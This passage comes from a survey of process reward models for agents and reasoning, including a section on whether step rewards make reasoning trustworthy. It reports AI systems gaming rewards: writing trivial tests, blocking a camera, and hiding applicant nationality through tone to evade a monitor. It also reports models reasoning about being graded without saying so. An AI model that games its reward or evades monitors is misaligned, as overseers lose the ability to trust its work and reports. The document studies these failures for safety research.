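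Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, an AI system that writes formal proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow every inference in such a proof, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original, and a small translation error can make a theorem worthless. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "every even prime greater than 2" instead, the statement would be trivially true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. Every step would be valid, but the proof wouldn't establish the conjecture.

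### Learning the value of an action

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent types commands to do things like heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Its actions are rarely right or wrong the way a step of algebra is. Opening an empty cupboard is sensible if the agent hasn't looked there yet.

AgentPRM, which Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduced, therefore scores an action by how well attempts that include it turn out. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the value of action a in situation s is

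$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}R(\tau)$$

G(s, a) is the set of recorded attempts that took action a in situation s, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If five attempts open the fridge after the same history and three of them succeed, the value is 0.6. If only one attempt does so, the value is 0 or 1, which is an unreliable estimate. The PRM learns to predict these averages and can then estimate values for situations that no attempt has reached.

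This method needs attempts that share the same history, so the agent tries each task several times. Unlike VinePPO, it doesn't require new completions from the middle of an attempt. Training cycles through three stages: collecting 10,000 attempts, training the PRM on the averages, and training the policy to choose actions that the PRM scores highly. The policy has to stay close to its previous version because the PRM was trained only on that version's behaviour. The policy could still eventually exploit a PRM trained on too few attempts.

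Over three cycles, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. When the PRM also chose among 16 candidates at each turn, success reached 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only prompted and had no training on the game, reached 76.1%. That comparison shows the benefit of training on the task but gives little evidence of whether step values work better than an outcome reward.

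### One question per action

DM-PRM replaces the trained PRM with an existing general model. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It receives the log of an attempt and, for each action, a question about whether the action made progress toward completing the task. If the probability of "yes" is p, the action's credit is

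$$c=\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all actions in all attempts at the same task. Training adds this credit, times a weight, to the ordinary advantage. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An outcome check gives no information about the task in those groups, but the credits still separate useful actions from useless ones.

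The team trained a 1.5B-parameter policy with GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, each with and without the credits. GraphGPO extends GiGPO's comparisons at shared states to a graph of all visited states.

| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
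| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are far larger than those in the mathematics experiments. They shrink to two to seven points when the base method already assigns credit to individual actions, so most of the improvement over GRPO seems to come from having any form of step credit. Asking the questions cost less than $20 per training run and took under 2% of the time.

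On WebShop, the formula above taught the agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low on average while searches score high. Suppose the mean over all actions is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, and purchases average 0.2. A fairly good purchase that scores 0.4 gets a credit of −0.4, so training discourages it. The team instead compared each action only with others of the same type, which changes this purchase's credit to +0.8. The team could see the need for this change before training by checking the average score of each type of action.

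A simple rule did not work as a substitute for the reward model. The rule gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one, and 0 to the rest. The policy learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in familiar rooms 11.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

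Jev's answers are still learned scores, and DM-PRM uses them without checking them. ProVer, tested on similar tasks, gives credit only if fresh continuations support its judge's proposal. DM-PRM's policy showed no sign of exploiting Jev's answers within 150 rounds, but some of the collapses in mathematics came only after several hundred steps. Jev is also told whether the attempt succeeded, and the question for ALFWorld specifies which actions count as useful. A new environment needs a new question, and possibly another correction like the one for purchases.

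### Logic and evidence in search tasks

An agent that answers questions by searching documents can reason correctly from the wrong evidence. Suppose the question is which country a film's director was born in, and the search returns a different film with the same title. A verifier that checks only logic would accept each inference, and if the two directors were born in the same country, the agent's answer would also be right.

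*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a verifier to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved documents support it. A 32B model labelled the steps of about 32,000 attempts and gave a reason for each label. It kept labelling steps after an error because an agent can recover from a bad search with a better one. An 8B generative verifier then learned to produce the same kind of labels and reasons.

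The verifier helps select training data for the policy instead of rewarding it directly. A tree search tries several next steps from the same point and scores each one by the verifier's verdict and by how well the attempts that continue from it turn out. Direct preference optimization then trains the policy on pairs of better and worse steps, making the better step more likely relative to the worse one. Because the pairs come from a finished dataset, the policy cannot search for weaknesses in the verifier during training.

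On five question-answering benchmarks, a 7B policy trained this way gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time on average, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1, which was trained on final answers alone. In a more direct test of the verifier, a policy trained on pairs built only from final answers scored 32.7%, so the verifier itself added 1.8 points. The verifier's training labels are also uncertain. In a check of 500 samples, they agreed with the judgements of Claude Opus 4.7 with a kappa of 0.61, which measures agreement between two models rather than with people.

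PRMs trained for other subjects did badly here. When the Qwen team's 7B mathematics PRM picked the best of up to 128 attempts, its choices got worse as the number of attempts grew, and were often worse than a majority vote. The same happened with VersaPRM, which covers several subjects. Kim and colleagues attribute this to attempts that seem plausible but that the documents don't support.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) bases credit on final answers instead. It groups the facts that different attempts found and rewards a fact if attempts containing it succeed more often than average. In the film example, a fact about the wrong director could earn credit because it leads to the right answer.

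### Checking what the agent produces

Some parts of an agent's work can be checked without any learned model. The plug-and-play verifier of Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, extracts such parts, which the paper calls artifacts, and applies a fixed check for each domain:

| Domain | What a program checks |
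|---|---|
| Questions answered from documents | whether cited text appears in the source |
| Programming | whether the agent's own tests give the recorded result when run again |
| Questions about images | whether a recorded crop can be reproduced and the answer matches the agent's claim |
| Mathematics | whether numerical equalities are true |

The scores for one attempt add up to at most 1, so extra artifacts can't raise the total without limit. Training uses only the outcome reward for the first 50 updates and then mixes in the process reward with a random weight. A 4B policy trained this way averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 45.0% under ordinary GRPO and 46.4% when a 9B language model judged each step. The most reliable single result is on HotpotQA, which has thousands of test questions, where accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.2%. On questions about images, the language-model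 judge did slightly better than the fixed checks, which don't assess whether the agent understood the picture.

Each check establishes only the property it tests. Step 3 of the algebra example contains the true equality −9/−3 = 3, so the mathematics check would pass the step and miss the false rule beside the equality. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues rewarded a model only for retrieving evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. Its accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. Combining the same reward with the outcome reward gave 61.4%.

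A program can check whole actions if it can already solve the task. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses such a solver to find the best actions at each point and rewards the agent for choosing one of them. This works for structured problems with a reliable solver, but most office work or research has no such solver.

### Written rules as a step check

Medical reviewers who combine results from clinical trials have to judge how likely each trial is to be biased. The standard guidelines break this judgement into fixed questions, such as whether the people enrolling patients could foresee which treatment each would get. A decision tree turns the answers into a rating. If the enrollers could foresee the treatment, for example, the risk of bias from randomization is rated high.

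In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used this structure to train a 7B policy. At each step, a program checks whether the policy addresses the right question and gives the reference answer, and the final rating earns a further reward. On the main test set, the ratings were 87.9% accurate, compared with 81.5% with the outcome reward alone. Accuracy rose by 2.1 and 3.9 points on two other test sets.

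Learned scorers did worse. With the same outcome reward, adding step scores from a language model gave 78.2% accuracy, and adding scores from a medical PRM gave 76.8%. The paper describes both as improvements on outcome-only training, but in its results both lowered accuracy. Rule-based step rewards without the outcome reward gave only 40.2%.

The method is less certain than it sounds. The program compares answers exactly, but a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the reference answers for the steps, and humans then checked the annotations. The decision tree guarantees the right rating for a given set of answers, but not that the answers describe the trial correctly. *MetaRigor* (2026), a system for combining medical evidence, also has a model answer the questions and select the evidence, while programs apply the rules.

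Rules can fully check a model's reasons when the inputs are already structured data. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that decide who may access a computer system. Its setting has 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. The program can then compute exactly whether the reasons a model cites are the real ones.

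### Which checks are firmer than a learned score?

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) distinguishes checks that guarantee a property from checks that catch only some violations. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader, AgentPRM, DM-PRM and PRO-Step's verifier are all of the second, weaker kind, because each is a model that can be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks learned verifiers below executable checks for this reason.

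Lean and the access-policy program give the strongest guarantees, within what their formal statements and rules cover. Rerunning a test or finding a quotation in its source is just as certain but establishes much less. The medical rules lie in between, because their last inference is exact but relies on inexact answers.

Even a step reward based on a firm check may not be enough on its own. The evidence reward and the medical step reward both worked poorly without an outcome reward, because a policy can get individual pieces right without completing the task. Lean avoids this problem because a proof is finished only when no goals remain, so checking every step of a complete proof also checks the outcome.

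## Does rewarding the steps make a model's reasoning more trustworthy?

Early advocates of process supervision expected it to make models safer as well as more accurate. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had produced any results, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They argue that people could trust an AI system for the same reason if developers divided its task into small pieces that people understand and trained the system to do each piece well.

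A system rewarded for its reasoning steps could help with questions whose answers come too late to train on, like the effects of a policy over several decades. Its training would also do less to encourage gaming the evaluation. A system trained on results gets the same reward whether those results are good or only look good to whoever measures them. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier than doing the job.

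Uesato and colleagues made two points, which they said no one had yet tested. The first is that annotators approve steps they understand, so rewarding steps favors reasoning that people can follow. Training on results may instead produce a strategy that nobody can follow, if that is the easiest way to a good result. The second is that rewarding steps has the drawback of requiring someone who understands the task. A program can improve a chip layout using only measurements of power and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

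Their second point is about tampering, which means corrupting the source of the feedback. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

Lightman and colleagues made the boldest claim, that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also wrote that it has a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better.

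### What the argument takes for granted

Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems unlike a policy trained with a PRM. In one of their examples, separate networks write search queries, extract passages and summarize them, and each learns its task from human demonstrations or feedback. A policy is a single network, and although people can inspect the steps of its written solution, the network itself isn't divided into parts they understand.

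The safety argument also assumes that a high score means a person would endorse the step. Monte Carlo labels don't measure that. They estimate how often a step leads to a correct final answer, so they would reward even the false rule about fractions in the algebra example. Progress rewards and PRIME's step rewards also come from final answers. The argument applies only to labels that mark whether a step is sound, such as those in PRM800K or from a formal checker. It applies to an LLM judge's labels to the extent that the judge's standards match a person's, and policies have learned to get higher scores from such judges through style.

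The evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from experiments that used process supervision to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. In later training experiments, gains were more reliable when process scores were added to an outcome check. But the outcome check still rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, an incentive that process supervision was supposed to remove.

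Mathematics is also an easy test of the claim, because rewarding good steps and rewarding good results mostly encourage the same behavior there. In tasks where bad behavior improves the measured result, a safer method would have to score worse on that measure. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how far their result would extend beyond mathematics.

### Approving an action before its results are known

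Step rewards don't remove the incentive to game results if training uses them in the ordinary way, because each action still gets credit for every reward that follows. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind change what an action gets credit for:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+\text{approval}_t$$

Here r_t is the immediate reward for the action at step t, and the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each action looks sensible to the overseer in advance. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects later.

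The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. The third was a simulated grid with no language model.

| Environment | Intended behavior | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | write good tests for a problem, then code that passes them | trivial tests, then code that passes them without solving the problem |
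| Loan review | summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | summaries whose tone reveals the nationality |
| Blocks and a camera | push one block into a hole, which ends the task when the camera sees it | blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks |

In the programming task, a language model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, and all ten tests use isosceles triangles. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the one trained the ordinary way, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

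The team built the loan task's data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained policy almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. Its accuracy fell sharply when the team changed only the nationality on the applications. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality, so they were less accurate than the ordinary policy's, but about as accurate as is possible without that information.

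In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still revealed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that crediting a step with later rewards can train a model to coordinate two steps, but weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the indirect wording.

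The outcome depended on the source of the approval. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. This is close to a Monte Carlo label, with the frozen model as the completer. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step labels built from observed results, including Math-Shepherd's.

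In the grid, each block in the hole earns 1 and each move costs 0.01. If the intended solution pushes in one block in 10 moves and the hack pushes in two in 30, the intended solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.70, so an agent that plans far enough ahead prefers the hack. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one block, as intended. With very noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but it used the hack again when it looked too far ahead.

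MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. But MONA doesn't limit a model to copying its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval of each action equals the result an expert could expect after it, the ideal MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. They still don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring there.

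MONA does not prevent single-step hacks either. In the programming task, the policy could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The greetings and empty replies that ruined several PURE runs also needed only one step. An outcome check guards against such replies, but MONA deliberately withholds credit for later results. Outcome checks suit mathematics, where including the answer key in the reward is fairly safe because the key is hard to corrupt. Credit for later results is more dangerous when the policy can influence how its own work is judged, as it could by writing the tests, so MONA is better suited to those tasks.

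### A sound step may not be the real reason

A PRM can judge whether a written step is sound, but not whether the step describes how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal activations, which the written steps don't necessarily represent. For example, a model that remembers the answer to a famous problem can write a correct derivation that it didn't use to get the answer.

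In one pair of loan summaries, the applicants were identical except for nationality, each earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the English applicant's warned of very little disposable income. The warning is accurate, since only $355 was left over, and a step verifier could reasonably pass it. But the difference in nationality caused the summaries to differ.

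Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model often reasons about being graded, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". A PRM can't score reasoning that isn't written down. And optimizing the written reasoning can make it a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

### The solution and the private working

In the early studies, models wrote a single text that was both the reasoning and the solution, so the studies didn't need to distinguish the two. Many current models first produce long private reasoning and then a separate answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on AI safety, training shapes this reasoning only indirectly, by rewarding the answers it leads to. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would penalize in an answer, such as an intention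 to misbehave, which a monitoring program can flag.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". If rewards depend only on results, training does not directly reward reasoning that hides a bad objective. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the reasoning to private thoughts that nobody punishes. The company also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look acceptable.

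For a model's private reasoning, this reverses the position of OpenAI's 2023 study, in which Lightman and colleagues wanted training to favor reasoning that people endorse. Pachocki wants training to leave the reasoning alone so that people can see what it contains, including what they would not endorse. Both approaches aim at safety, but a developer can't fully apply both to the same reasoning.

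The rule against supervising a model's reasoning is getting harder to follow. Pachocki says that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and that many of these interactions need supervision. Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning and at solving problems without it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although keeping it useful for this purpose is a core goal of the company's research. Leaving the reasoning unsupervised is evidently not enough to keep it informative.

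Other developers may depend less on readable reasoning. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticizes Anthropic for accidentally exposing its models' reasoning to training rewards. It warns that such incidents can mislead people about how well aligned the models are, but adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

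The case for rewarding sound steps is strongest when a solution is written for a reader. A student needs an explanation that is correct and easy to follow, and a proof is valid however the model found it. But a rejected loan applicant needs the real reason for the decision, and the steps can be sound without giving it.

A model's private reasoning is useful for monitoring because it can reveal false starts, doubts and bad ideas. A PRM trained to find the first error would penalize many of these, even when the model later corrects them. A developer can score only the steps of the solution, but the reward will still influence the private reasoning indirectly because the same network writes both.
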